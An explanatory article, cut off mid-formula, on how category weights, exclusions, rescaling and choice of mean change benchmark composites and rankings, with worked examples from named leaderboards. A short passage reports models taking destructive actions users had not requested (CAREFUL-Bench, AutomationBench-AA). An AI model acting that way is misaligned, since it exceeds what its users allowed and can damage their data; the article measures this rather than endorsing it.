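# How excluding or reweighting question categories changes benchmark composite scores, and why results should be reported by category

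## What a composite score is and how it is calculated

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Each question or task is an item. Most large benchmarks group their items into categories, each meant to test one kind of ability or behaviour, such as legal knowledge, algebra or admitting ignorance. A system gets a score in each category, usually the percentage of items it got right. A composite score combines the category scores into a single number, nearly always using some kind of average.

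A composite score depends on the systems' answers, but also on which categories the evaluator includes and how much weight each one gets. Changing either the categories or the weights can change the composite even when every answer stays the same, and sometimes it changes which system ranks first.

A single number makes systems easier to compare and the results easier to report. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) describe a benchmark as a collection of datasets, a metric for each, and a criterion for summarising the results. They note that people use the resulting public rankings, or leaderboards, to compare new systems and to choose one for practical work. In August 2026, for example, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had scored 52 on a well-known index.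 DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, with 1.7 trillion parameters, scored just one point higher. Making the same comparison with nine separate test results would take a table.

Composite scores can be compared only if the models were evaluated on the same tests, and for a long time they were not. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) chose 16 core test scenarios and found that earlier work had evaluated each model on an average of 17.9 per cent of them. Some prominent models had no scenario in common.

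Shared suites of tasks were one remedy. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) averaged scores on nine English-language tasks, including judging sentiment and spotting paraphrases. The best systems passed the human average within about a year, so a harder successor, SuperGLUE, followed in 2019. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test now known as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The Intelligence Index, a composite in current use, combines nine evaluations in four categories. It is produced by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, and Willison used it to compare Qwen with DeepSeek.

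### The formula

Write $s_c$ for a system's score in category $c$, and $w_c$ for the weight of that category, meaning the share of the composite that it supplies. The composite $S$ is

$$S = \sum_c w_c \times s_c, \qquad \text{where } \sum_c w_c = 1.$$

A composite score is the sum of the category scores, each multiplied by its weight. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives Knowledge Work, Coding, Science and General a weight of 0.25 each in version 5.0.1 of the index (November 2026). The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka lists Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. With these weights, the total comes to 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. Raschka warns that rounding, and one component that Artificial Analysis freezes, can make the calculated and official totals differ slightly. The total is a poor description of any of the four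 categories, as it is nearly 15 points below the model's best category score and twice its worst.

In this formula, one more point in category $c$ raises the composite by $w_c$ regardless of the system's current score there, so a high score in one category can offset a low score in another. Rofin and colleagues call this the compensatory principle and consider it questionable. They prefer rules borrowed from voting theory, which rank the systems on each task and combine those ranks into an overall order. Most benchmarks still use an average, usually without justifying the choice.

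Category scores are often composites themselves. In the Intelligence Index, the 25 per cent for Science consists of 15 per cent from a set of 70 scientific tasks in a computer terminal and 10 per cent from 40 research-level physics problems. Artificial Analysis chooses these weights and can change them. In June 2026 it moved from four equal categories to weights of 34 per cent for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), 24 for coding, 24 for scientific reasoning and 18 for general ability. By October it had returned to 25 per cent each and replaced several of the tests inside the categories. The company also publishes indexes for single professions, in which it weights each capability by how often the work requires it, according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*. These weights therefore have a stated reason, and the same test results produce different composites for an accountant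 and a nurse.

### Micro and macro averages

Two sets of weights are common enough to have names. The micro average is the mean over all items: count the correct answers in the whole benchmark and divide by the number of questions. It may look as if this involves no weights, but it does. Suppose category $c$ has $n_c$ items, of which the system gets $k_c$ right, and the benchmark has $N$ items in all. Then

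$$\frac{\sum_c k_c}{N} = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N} \times \frac{k_c}{n_c},$$

and since $k_c / n_c$ is the category score, the weight of each category is $n_c / N$, its share of the items. The macro average is the mean of the category scores. With $C$ categories, each has a weight of $1/C$, whatever its size.

In lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, a single setting switches between the micro average, which is the default, and the macro average. *Groups & Benchmarks*, part of the program's documentation, gives the example of one subject with 200 questions and another with 50. The larger subject counts four times as much as the smaller under the micro average, but they count equally under the macro average.

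Both conventions are used for MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues computed a micro average, the accuracy across all 14,079 test questions. Every subject has at least 100 questions, and one with exactly 100 counts for 0.7 per cent of the score, compared with 1.8 per cent under equal weighting. Meta reports macro averages unless it states otherwise. For the largest Llama 3.1 model after its final training, with five worked examples in the prompt, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports an MMLU score of 87.3, while Meta's *Llama 3 Evaluation Details* gives a micro average of 87.71. The two averages are equal when all categories are the same size or when a system does equally well in all of them, and they stay close when a category's size has little to do with the system's score in it.

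Macro and micro averages would weight GLUE's tasks very differently, because its test sets range from 146 items, for a task about what pronouns refer to, to 391,000 pairs of questions from Quora. Weighted by size, the Quora pairs would make up about 92 per cent of the composite and the pronoun task 0.03 per cent. Wang and colleagues used a macro average, which gives each of the nine tasks 11.1 per cent. They could not have used a strict micro average anyway, because some tasks are scored by correlation rather than by a count of right answers.

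In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) took the simple approach of weighting all tasks equally because they lacked "a fair criterion" for setting the weights. That seems reasonable, but it leaves open whether the tasks deserve equal weight.

### An invented example

The benchmark and the two systems below are invented, with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The benchmark has 1,000 questions about documents that the systems receive. Of these questions, 100 are unanswerable, which means the documents do not contain the answer and the correct response is to say so.

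| Category | Items | System A (%) | System B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 600 | 80 | 76 |
| Reasoning | 300 | 70 | 66 |
| Unanswerable | 100 | 20 | 80 |

System A is slightly better wherever an answer exists. Where none exists, it usually gives one regardless, and system B usually declines.

The micro average is the percentage of all questions answered correctly. A has 480 + 210 + 20 = 710 correct answers out of 1,000, or 71.0 per cent, and B has 456 + 198 + 80 = 734, or 73.4 per cent. The macro average is the mean of the three category percentages, which is 56.7 for A and 74.0 for B. If the publisher leaves out the unanswerable questions and averages over the remaining 900, A has 690 correct answers, or 76.7 per cent, and B has 654, or 72.7 per cent.

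| Rule | Weights (factual, reasoning, unanswerable) | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro average | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 71.0 | 73.4 | B, by 2.4 |
| Macro average | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 56.7 | 74.0 | B, by 17.3 |
| Micro average without unanswerable questions | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 76.7 | 72.7 | A, by 4.0 |

The last row shows a ranking reversal, in which A overtakes B although neither system's answers have changed. Excluding a category from the composite is also a choice of weights, because it sets that category's weight to zero and scales up the others so that they sum to one again. The two systems have equal composite scores at some weight between zero and 0.10 for the unanswerable questions.

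A's composite varies by 20 points across the three rows, and B's by little more than one point. B's category scores are close together, so the weights hardly affect its composite. A has one very weak category, so its composite depends heavily on that category's weight.

All three rows are calculated correctly. Someone whose questions always have an answer in the documents has good reason to use the last row and choose A. But A would be a bad choice for a law firm searching its files for clauses that may not exist, because when there is no answer, A fails to decline four times out of five and may invent one. The calculation shows both users which ranking each set of weights produces, but it can't settle which user's weights are right.

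### What "inflated" means

A score is inflated when readers think it covers more questions than its publisher counted. System A's 76.7 per cent is correct for 900 answerable questions, but it is inflated if the publisher reports it as A's score "on the benchmark" and readers assume that this includes the unanswerable questions. Labelling it as A's score on the answerable questions would fix this.

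Under this definition, an inflated score can be lower than the original. B's score falls from 73.4 to 72.7 when the unanswerable questions are removed, but with the wrong label it would still be inflated, because readers would think it covered questions it doesn't. "Inflated" is a slightly awkward word for that case, but the definition focuses on what the publisher counted, which outsiders can check much more easily than the publisher's motives.

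Deliberate deceit requires someone who knows that readers will misunderstand and wants them to, but ordinary averaging can mislead readers without anyone intending it. In July 2019 the best GLUE average was 88.4, against an estimated human score of 87.1, yet Wang and colleagues report in *SuperGLUE* that this system beat the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks. Microsoft's DeBERTa model soon passed the human score on SuperGLUE too, with 90.3 against 89.8. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautioned that this result did not mean AI had surpassed people on every task. Readers who skip such a caution come away with an inflated view of the model, even though the publisher has been open. It is more tempting to read too much into a score when the benchmark has a broad name and reputation. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how GLUE and SuperGLUE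 came to be treated as general markers of progress for the whole field of language processing.

Bugs in marking can also change a composite score. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, used to run a leaderboard for them that included a category of hard mathematics problems. The marking program looked for the answer in one prescribed closing sentence and often failed to recognise correct answers in any other form. The category therefore measured whether models followed a format as well as whether they could do mathematics, though readers took it to measure mathematics alone. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company replaced the program and re-marked all 3,751 models. Mathematics scores rose by 4.66 points on average. The top four models overall kept their places, but some others climbed 200 places or more, so part of their rivals'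 earlier lead had come from the marking.

Leaving items out sometimes improves a composite score, as it did when Hugging Face earlier dropped an entire reading test, DROP, from the same leaderboard. The test's scoring code could reject a correct "10" merely because a line break followed it, according to Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post on the test.

A milder case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports a score of 74.9 per cent for the new model, notes that this omits 23 problems that could not run on the company's infrastructure, and lists them. GPT-5's score on the full 500 would be about 71.5 per cent if it had failed all 23 and about 76.1 if it had solved them all. The true effect of such omissions is probably much smaller. The research group Epoch AI, in *SWE-bench Verified*, leaves out 16 problems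 for similar reasons and calls the practice fairly common. It calculates that the omission could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, and it found that one model, GPT-5 Mini, scored 59.8 per cent without the 16 problems and 59.9 with them.

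## How the choice of weights decides which system leads

In the invented example, system A scores 4 points more than system B on factual questions, 4 points more on reasoning and 60 points less on unanswerable questions. Anyone who knows these three gaps and the weights can work out which system leads. Write $a_c$ and $b_c$ for the two systems' scores in category $c$, and $d_c = a_c - b_c$ for the gap between them. Subtracting B's composite from A's gives

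$$S_A - S_B = \sum_c w_c a_c - \sum_c w_c b_c = \sum_c w_c d_c.$$

The gap between the composites is a weighted average of the category gaps. If A leads in every category, all the gaps are positive, so their average is positive too and no set of weights can put B ahead. If B leads in even one category, some set of weights puts B ahead, because an evaluator could give that category all the weight.

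Changing the weights can reverse the order of some pairs of systems but not others. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 language models on nine metrics, using 800 financial questions that require the model to fetch data with software tools. Claude Opus 4.6 came first overall and Claude Sonnet 4.6 second. They tie on the factual correctness of the final answer, and Opus is ahead on the other eight metrics, so no weights would put Sonnet ahead of Opus. GPT-5.4 came third overall but has the best score for factual correctness, so enough weight on that metric would put it first.

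Finding some weights that would reverse a ranking shows very little, though. *HandWorldBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models that generate video of hands handling objects, scoring them on six equally weighted categories. Hand2World came last with a composite of 34.4, against 55.5 for the leader, JointControlVideo, yet it had the best average for hand fidelity. For Hand2World to overtake JointControlVideo, hand fidelity would need about 87 per cent of the weight, which probably nobody would defend.

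### The break-even weight

The weight at which two systems tie is the break-even weight. To find it for a single category, keep the other categories in fixed proportion to one another. Let $g$ be A's average lead over B in those other categories, $h$ be B's lead in the category of interest, and $u$ be that category's weight. Then

$$S_A - S_B = (1-u)\,g - u\,h,$$

which is zero when

$$u = \frac{g}{g+h}.$$

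For the invented example, keep factual and reasoning questions at their original ratio of 2:1. A's average lead on them is $g = (2 \times 4 + 1 \times 4)/3 = 4$, and B's lead on unanswerable questions is $h = 60$. The break-even weight is $4/64$, or 6.25 per cent. B leads once unanswerable questions count for more than that, and A leads when they count for less. (Here any other ratio would give the same answer, because A happens to lead by 4 points in both categories. Usually the ratio matters.)

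The benchmark has 900 answerable questions, so 60 unanswerable ones would make up 6.25 per cent of the items. If the developers had written 59 unanswerable questions instead of 100, and both systems had kept the same percentage scores in each category, A would have led on the micro average, but B would have led with 61. A category with very little weight can decide the ranking when the gap between the systems is much larger in that category than in the others.

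In FinTrace, each metric supplies 11 per cent of the composite. GPT-5.4 overtakes Sonnet once factual correctness counts for more than about 25 per cent, and overtakes Opus at about 48 per cent. A reasonable person might choose either weight, unlike Hand2World's 87 per cent. A financial analyst may well care about a correct final answer as much as about everything else combined.

### Hidden weights

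Evaluators often set weights without deciding to, most commonly through category sizes, which determine the weights in a micro average. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell how urgently a person needs medical care, on a four-level scale from monitoring the problem at home to going to an emergency department immediately. Of the 527 cases with a single clear answer, 262 are emergencies and 77 can be monitored at home, so emergencies make up half of the accuracy score. This weight reflects what material was available, since 188 of the emergencies come from one existing dataset, from which the researchers took cases about emergency referrals.

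A high share of emergencies also helps some models more than others. When asked to choose one of the four levels, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 260 of the 262 emergencies correctly but only about 60 per cent of the remaining cases. Its overall accuracy of 79.3 per cent was the second best, but it would be lower on a benchmark with a smaller share of emergencies.

Equal category weights make each item in a small category count for more than an item in a large one. In the Artificial Analysis index, the 40 physics problems have the same total weight as the 1,000 difficult academic questions in HLE-Diamond, so one physics problem counts as much as 25 of those questions.

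An ability also gets more weight when several metrics measure it. FinTrace has three metrics for the quality of a model's working and two for the quality of its final output. Averaging all nine metrics equally makes the working count 1.5 times as much as the output, although Cao and colleagues did not argue that it matters more. They do point out that the composite relies heavily on an LLM judge, a language model that marks other models' work, which supplies six of the nine metrics and so 67 per cent of the composite.

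Sorting metrics into categories doesn't always prevent double counting. In HandWorldBench, one metric measures whether a handled object reaches the required state, and another measures whether it also stays there. The two metrics belong to different categories, but they rank the eleven models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean the same order), so a model that is good at changing objects gets credit for it twice.

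A benchmark can also give one data source extra weight by using it for more than one task. The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, a suite of 19 image-recognition tasks, uses a collection of computer-drawn scenes called CLEVR for two of them. In CLEVR-Count, the model counts the objects in a scene, and in CLEVR-Dist, it estimates how far away the nearest one is. Under an equal average over tasks, CLEVR makes up two nineteenths of the composite, or 10.5 per cent, and a model that handles drawings of simple shapes well may score higher on both tasks.

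### What happens when researchers change the weights

All three research teams recalculated their rankings with other weights, and two measured the effect with Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and -1 for reversed ones.

Cao and colleagues recalculated the FinTrace ranking after leaving out each of the nine metrics in turn, giving groups of metrics equal weight in two different ways, and replacing the mean with the median. Kendall's tau between the original and new rankings never fell below 0.974, which for 13 models (78 pairs) means that at most one pair changed places in any test. In the tests with regrouped metrics and with the median, that pair was Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, whose original scores were 0.589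 and 0.585. The top three models stayed the same throughout.

None of these tests gives factual correctness more than 17 per cent of the composite, and it would need a weight of 48 per cent for GPT-5.4 to take first place. The ranking is robust for readers who think the nine metrics matter about equally, but the tests are of little use to readers who mainly want correct answers.

Linzmayer and colleagues made a larger change by giving AcuityBench's four levels of urgency equal weight, which cut the weight of emergencies from 50 to 25 per cent. Six of the 66 pairs of models switched order (tau = 0.818), and at least one model moved three ranks. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first and Llama 3.3 70B stayed last. Every model's accuracy fell because the models were generally better at emergencies than at less urgent cases.

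HandWorldBench is the most thorough of the three studies. Wang, Xu and colleagues let each of the six category weights vary from half to one and a half times its original value of one sixth, and calculated the ranking for 88,913 combinations. JointControlVideo always came first. No model moved more than three places, and 47 of the 55 pairs of models kept the same order across the whole range. Most of the uncertainty was in the middle of the ranking, where four models have composite scores between 45.9 and 47.3.

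| Benchmark | Models | Change in weights | Pairs that changed order | Overall leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinTrace | 13 | Groups of metrics weighted equally | 1 of 78 | Same |
| AcuityBench | 12 | Four levels of urgency weighted equally | 6 of 66 | Same |
| HandWorldBench | 11 | Each category between 8.3 and 25 per cent | 8 of 55, under at least one combination | Same |

JointControlVideo ranks first, but its lead over HunyuanVideo 1.5 falls from 3.3 points with equal weights to 0.5 with the least favourable combination of weights. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 200 of the 500 cases, the smallest lead was 1.0 point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from -0.2 to 2.3, so a different sample of cases might have eliminated the lead.

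On some parts of the benchmark, the leader does change with the weights. Of the 500 cases, 322 show human hands, 108 simulated robot hands and 70 real robot hands. On human hands, either JointControlVideo or HunyuanVideo 1.5 can come first. On simulated hands, Wan2.1 leads JointControlVideo by 49.9 to 48.1, but this lead depends on three videos. One metric checks whether an object's details are the same when it comes back into view, and it applies to only three of the simulated cases. Wan2.1 scored 100 per cent on them and JointControlVideo 33. The metric makes up one twelfth of the composite, so each of the three videos is worth 2.8 points, more than Wan2.1's lead. Halving the metric's weight puts JointControlVideo ahead by 48.2 to 47.0.

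### Why some rankings hold and others don't

A small lead is easier to reverse than a large one, but the size of the lead is only half of the explanation. The other half is how unevenly the two systems perform across categories. Suppose an evaluator takes a share $T$ of the total weight away from some categories and gives it to others. The gap between two composites then changes by at most

$$T \times (d_{\max} - d_{\min}),$$

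where $d_{\max}$ and $d_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest category gaps between the systems. The order cannot change unless this product is at least as large as the lead.

In the invented example, B leads by 2.4 points on the micro average. The category gaps range from 4 points in A's favour to 60 in B's, a spread of 64. Dividing 2.4 by 64 gives 3.75 per cent, the difference between the original weight of 10 per cent and the break-even weight of 6.25 per cent.

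The same calculation applies to the HandWorldBench results. On simulated hands, Wan2.1 leads JointControlVideo by 1.8 points and the spread is about 42, so moving 4 per cent of the weight is enough to reverse the order. On real robot hands, JointControlVideo leads second-placed Wan2.2 by 7.9 points and the spread is only 15, so an evaluator would have to move more than half of the weight to reverse the order.

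The system that could take the lead with the smallest change in weights isn't always the runner-up, so comparing only the top two totals can miss it. EgoSim ranks fourth on real hands, slightly further behind the leader, JointControlVideo, than Wan2.2 is. But it scores 18 points higher than JointControlVideo for hand fidelity and 26 points lower for coherence over time, so moving about a fifth of the total weight from coherence to hand fidelity would put it in the lead.

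Rankings are therefore stable when the same systems do well in most categories, as in FinTrace, where Opus matches or beats Sonnet in every category. Changing the weights can more easily change the order when systems have similar totals but different strengths. This is more common in AcuityBench, where error rates on cases that should be managed at home range from 13 to 84 per cent, and the models with the fewest errors on those cases are not the ones that do best on emergencies.

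### Leaderboards that changed their weights

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model can use outside software by giving it a request and a list of functions and checking whether it calls the right function with the right inputs. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe how it developed from testing simple tool use to evaluating agents. According to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, version 4, released in July 2025, added tests of web search and memory and changed the weights.

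The new tests form the agentic category, which makes up 40 per cent of the composite. According to the documentation of EvalScope, a program for running benchmarks, tasks that take several turns of conversation make up another 30 per cent, and the live, non-live and hallucination categories make up 10 per cent each. The hallucination category contains requests that none of the available functions can meet, so the model should not call any.

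These weights differ greatly from the categories' shares of the items. By the counts EvalScope lists, the live and hallucination categories contain nearly half of the benchmark's 5,106 items but account for only 20 per cent of the composite score. The 800 multi-turn tasks are 16 per cent of the items but account for 30 per cent of the score, so one multi-turn task counts about five times as much as one live item.

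Because the agentic tests carry 40 per cent of the weight, a model that leads by 6 points on everything else loses first place if it trails by more than 9 points on them. Before version 4, its weakness on those tests would not have affected its rank. Readers can also get the order wrong by averaging the columns themselves. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) reports BFCL results in six columns and notes that the official average is not their simple mean. A simple mean would give the live, non-live and irrelevance columns half of the weight together, while the official formula gives them 30 per cent.

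The Intelligence Index switched from equal to unequal weights and back in 2026. Before the first change, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with 50 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 48. Version 4.1 then moved 9 per cent of the weight to the agents category. A one-point lead is certain to survive such a move only if the gap between the two models varies by less than about 11 points from category to category, and for models from different companies it may well vary by more.

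It is unclear whether the new weights alone changed any positions, because the company also changed some of the tests and new models had arrived. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Fable 5 first in version 4.1 with 60 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 56 and GPT-5.5 with 55. Version 5.0 changed the tests again. Raschka sensibly keeps the versions apart in his gallery of models, where a model without a version 5.0 total gets "N/A" even if it has an earlier score. Publishing the old results under the new weights would separate the effect of the weights from that of the changed tests, and it would take almost no work.

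### How to choose the weights

Weighting by item count is reasonable when the items are a fair sample of what people ask. A contributor to the GitHub discussion *How should we calculate the overall accuracy for V2-Live dataset?* defends it for BFCL's live function calls, arguing that the score should "reflect the real-life composition", so that the kinds of calls people make more often count for more.

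It is hard to know whether the sample is fair. In that version of the live dataset, 875 of the 2,251 items were requests that no available function could meet. Under item-count weights, a model that never called a function would score 39 per cent. That score would be right if about four in ten real requests were like that, but far too generous if such items were overrepresented because they were easier to collect. Linzmayer and colleagues say that their overall accuracy describes the mix of cases they released, not the mix that a deployed system would meet.

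Equal weights avoid that assumption. They suit an evaluator with no good reason to favour one category, as was the case for the SuperGLUE team, and they stop a large category from dominating the composite score. But they assume that the list of categories is well chosen. If the developers of the invented benchmark split the unanswerable questions into two categories, one for missing facts and one for false premises, their combined weight under a macro average rises from 33 to 50 per cent. If both systems score the same on each new category as they did on the original one, B's lead grows from 17.3 points to 28, even though the split adds no information about either system.

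For a particular user, it is usually better to base the weights on expected use. If a share $p_c$ of the user's requests falls in category $c$, and the benchmark's items resemble those requests, then $\sum_c p_c s_c$ is the proportion of requests that the system will get right. The break-even weight is then a share of requests, so the law firm should prefer B if more than one in sixteen of its searches is for something that isn't in the files. It could estimate that share by checking a few hundred past searches. A public leaderboard has no single user, so its publisher has to assume a mix of requests.

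Expected use still treats every mistake as equally bad. To allow for severity, let $L_c$ be the cost of a failure in category $c$. The expected cost per request is

$$\sum_c p_c L_c (1 - s_c),$$

so each category's weight should be proportional to $p_c L_c$, its frequency multiplied by the cost of failure. If inventing a clause does three times as much damage to the law firm as an ordinary mistake, B becomes the better choice once 2.2 per cent of searches have no answer, instead of 6.25.

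On AcuityBench, which model leads depends on how two kinds of error are weighted. A model can overstate the urgency of a case, which may send someone to hospital needlessly, or understate it, which may delay treatment. Claude Opus 4.7 overstated the urgency in 7.7 per cent of cases and understated it in 7.1 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro overstated it in 18.2 per cent and understated it in 2.5 per cent. Opus has fewer errors in total and leads on accuracy, but Gemini has the lower expected harm if understating the urgency is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as overstating it. GPT-5-mini, which overstated it in 5.5 per cent of cases and understated it in 16.5 per cent, comes out best only if overstating is more than four times as harmful as understating. This calculation treats all errors in the same direction alike, however large they are, and a clinician would probably want to refine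 it, but a ratio of 2.3 seems easy to defend when the missed case may be a heart attack.

Weighting errors by severity doesn't always change the ranking. BFCL grades multi-turn tasks only on the final state of a simulated service, so it misses some harmful steps along the way, and a model that asks for permission before deleting something fails the turn. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) rescored 11 open models with a penalty for destructive actions that the user had not requested. The ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but the leading model lost 14.5 points. A company deciding whether to give that model access to customer records would want to know about the loss, even though the model still ranks first.

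Severity weights require someone to put a number on harm, and people will disagree about the number. Some evaluators use a strict rule instead. In AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 office tasks within the Intelligence Index, a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone, however much of the task it completes. But the whole test makes up 5 per cent of the index, so a model that failed every task this way would lose at most 5 points.

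## How the averaging rule gives some categories more influence

Categories with equal weight in a composite can still affect the ranking very differently, because the gaps between systems are much larger in some categories than in others. Suppose a composite is the plain average of mathematics, where systems score between 40 and 80, and reading, where they score between 70 and 74. Differences in mathematics can move two systems up to 20 points apart on the composite, while differences in reading can move them at most 2 points apart. A system with the top reading score of 74 and a mathematics score of 60 averages 67.0, so it ranks below a system with the lowest reading score of 70 and a mathematics score of 65, which averages 67.5.

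### Spread and rescaling

HELM, a family of leaderboards from the Stanford University research centre CRFM, grew out of the study by Liang and colleagues. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) ranks 11 models by their plain mean score on five tests with very long inputs. Scores on HotPotQA, where the model combines facts from several documents, run from 0.35 to 0.70. Scores for summarising a novel run only from 0.110 to 0.176, because they measure how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, and even good summaries share little. Each test has a weight of 20 per cent, but the gap between the best and worst scores adds 0.070 to the composite for HotPotQA and only 0.013 for summaries. Llama 4 Scout has the best summary score but ranks eighth overall.

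One remedy is to stretch each test so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1:

$$s' = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}.$$

If we rescale all five tests this way, GPT-4.1 stays first, but three of the 55 pairs of models switch order. For example, Amazon Nova Premier goes from 0.003 ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to 0.036 behind it. Before rescaling, Premier leads by a total of 0.11 on two of the tests and trails by a total of 0.096 on the other three. Two of those three have narrow score ranges, so stretching them increases Premier's deficit.

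Rescaling effectively changes the category weights. Subtracting the minimum shifts every model equally, so only the division affects the gaps between models, and dividing by a small range acts like raising the category's weight. Here, rescaling is equivalent to giving summaries 48 per cent of the weight on the original scores. That seems a lot for a measure of shared wording, and some of the differences it magnifies may be noise. The range also depends on which models are in the table. Without the two weakest summarisers, it would shrink to 0.039, and the gaps between the remaining models would grow by another 69 per cent.

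A fixed baseline avoids this dependence on the other models. The usual choice is the score that guessing would earn, $b$, which is 50 per cent for true-or-false questions and 25 per cent for questions with four options. The rescaled score is

$$s' = \frac{s - b}{1 - b},$$

so guessing gets 0, a perfect score stays at 1, and every gap grows by a factor of $1/(1-b)$. True-or-false gaps double, and four-option gaps grow by a third. This can reverse a ranking too. Suppose system P scores 80 on true-or-false questions and 50 on open questions, where guessing earns nothing, and system Q scores 74 and 58. On the raw scores Q leads by 66 to 65. After the correction, P has 60 and 50, Q has 48 and 58, and P leads by 55 to 53.

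I would usually make this correction, since half of a true-or-false category's scale is otherwise unused.

 

### Arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means

The arithmetic mean of the category scores is the macro average. With $C$ categories, the geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the $C$-th root, and the harmonic mean divides $C$ by the sum of the reciprocals:

$$G = \Big(\prod_c s_c\Big)^{1/C}, \qquad H = \frac{C}{\sum_c 1/s_c}.$$

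All three are equal for a system with the same score in every category. For any other system the arithmetic mean is the highest and the harmonic mean the lowest, as with these two invented systems:

| System | Category 1 | Category 2 | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 90 | 40 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| S | 58 | 58 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 |

R leads under the arithmetic and geometric means, and S leads under the harmonic mean. For R, an extra point in the weak category raises the arithmetic mean as much as an extra point in the strong one, but it raises the geometric mean 2.25 times as much and the harmonic mean about five times as much. The geometric and harmonic means therefore weight the categories separately for each system, giving more weight to those where the system is weak.

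An advantage of the geometric mean is that multiplying every score in a category by the same number doesn't change the ranking. The ranking depends on the ratios between systems' scores, so a test on which every system scores low can still have a large effect. On the HELM Long Context results, the geometric mean would move Palmyra X5 from fourth to second, just ahead of GPT-4.1 mini, because it leads by 0.256 to 0.208 on a test of retrieving one passage from a long conversation. A drawback is that a single score of zero makes a system's geometric mean zero.

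If several programs each take an hour and an AI agent speeds them up by different factors, the harmonic mean of those factors is the speedup for the whole batch. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests how well agents speed up applications, and its main score ranks them in the same order as this harmonic mean when failed attempts count as no change. GPT-6 Astra has the highest main score, while Hy4-Preview has the highest geometric mean speedup, at 2.13 times. The geometric mean rises by the same proportion whether a program goes from 5 to 10 times its original speed or from 1 to 2 times, although the first change saves a tenth of the original running time and the second saves half.

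### Ten tasks out of 498

SWE-fficiency shows how far a harmonic mean can concentrate the weight. The benchmark has 498 tasks in which an agent must make real software run faster. Each task's score is the agent's speedup divided by a human expert's. The benchmark raises any score below 0.001 to 0.001, then takes the harmonic mean. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, audited the results of eight submissions, each an agent program running a different language model.

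A lower sum of reciprocals means a better score. A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent matches the expert's speedup and 0.5 if the agent doubles it, and no task can add less than zero. A task at the floor adds 1,000, about twice what all 498 tasks together would add if the agent matched the expert on every one.

For the eight submissions, the ten worst tasks supplied between 58.5 and 82.8 per cent of the sum, compared with 2 per cent if every task had equal influence. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task with a ratio of 0.00134 supplied 33.6 per cent. If Opus had matched the expert on that task, its score would have risen from 0.225 to about 0.339.

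How much a failure affects the score depends largely on the expert's speedup. The benchmark treats a failed or incorrect edit as no edit, which means a speedup of 1. If the expert made the program twice as fast, the agent's ratio is 0.5 and the task adds 2 to the sum. If the expert made it 500 times as fast, the same failure adds 500. It makes some sense to count the second failure more, because the agent missed a much bigger improvement, but few leaderboard readers would guess that one failure can count 250 times as much as another.

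To test the effect, Chen and colleagues raised the floor to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2. Six of the eight submissions changed rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs switched order. These are the official top four:

| Model | Official score | Official rank | Rank with higher floor | Median ratio to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 1 | 3 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 2 | 5 | 0.950 |
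| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 | 3 | 1 | 1.006 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 4 | 2 | 1.004 |

Opus 4.6 slightly beat the expert on its median task, yet its official score is 0.155, which does not mean "15 per cent of expert performance". Chen and colleagues object that a rank can reflect either broad performance or a few severe failures, and the score doesn't show which. They accept that a benchmark may reasonably penalise severe failures, and they do not recommend 0.5 as the correct floor.

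They also compared SWE-fficiency with GSO, a similar benchmark of 102 tasks that gives an agent full credit for a correct edit that matches the expert and none for one that falls just short. The two official rankings order 9 of 28 pairs of agents differently, and GPT-5 is second on one and seventh on the other. Scoring the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's rule reduces that number to 6, so the scoring rule explains part of the difference, and the tasks probably explain much of the rest.

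### Counting wins

An evaluator can avoid differences in spread altogether by using only the order of the systems in each category. The mean win rate is the average share of rivals that a system beats. With $n$ systems and $C$ categories, it is

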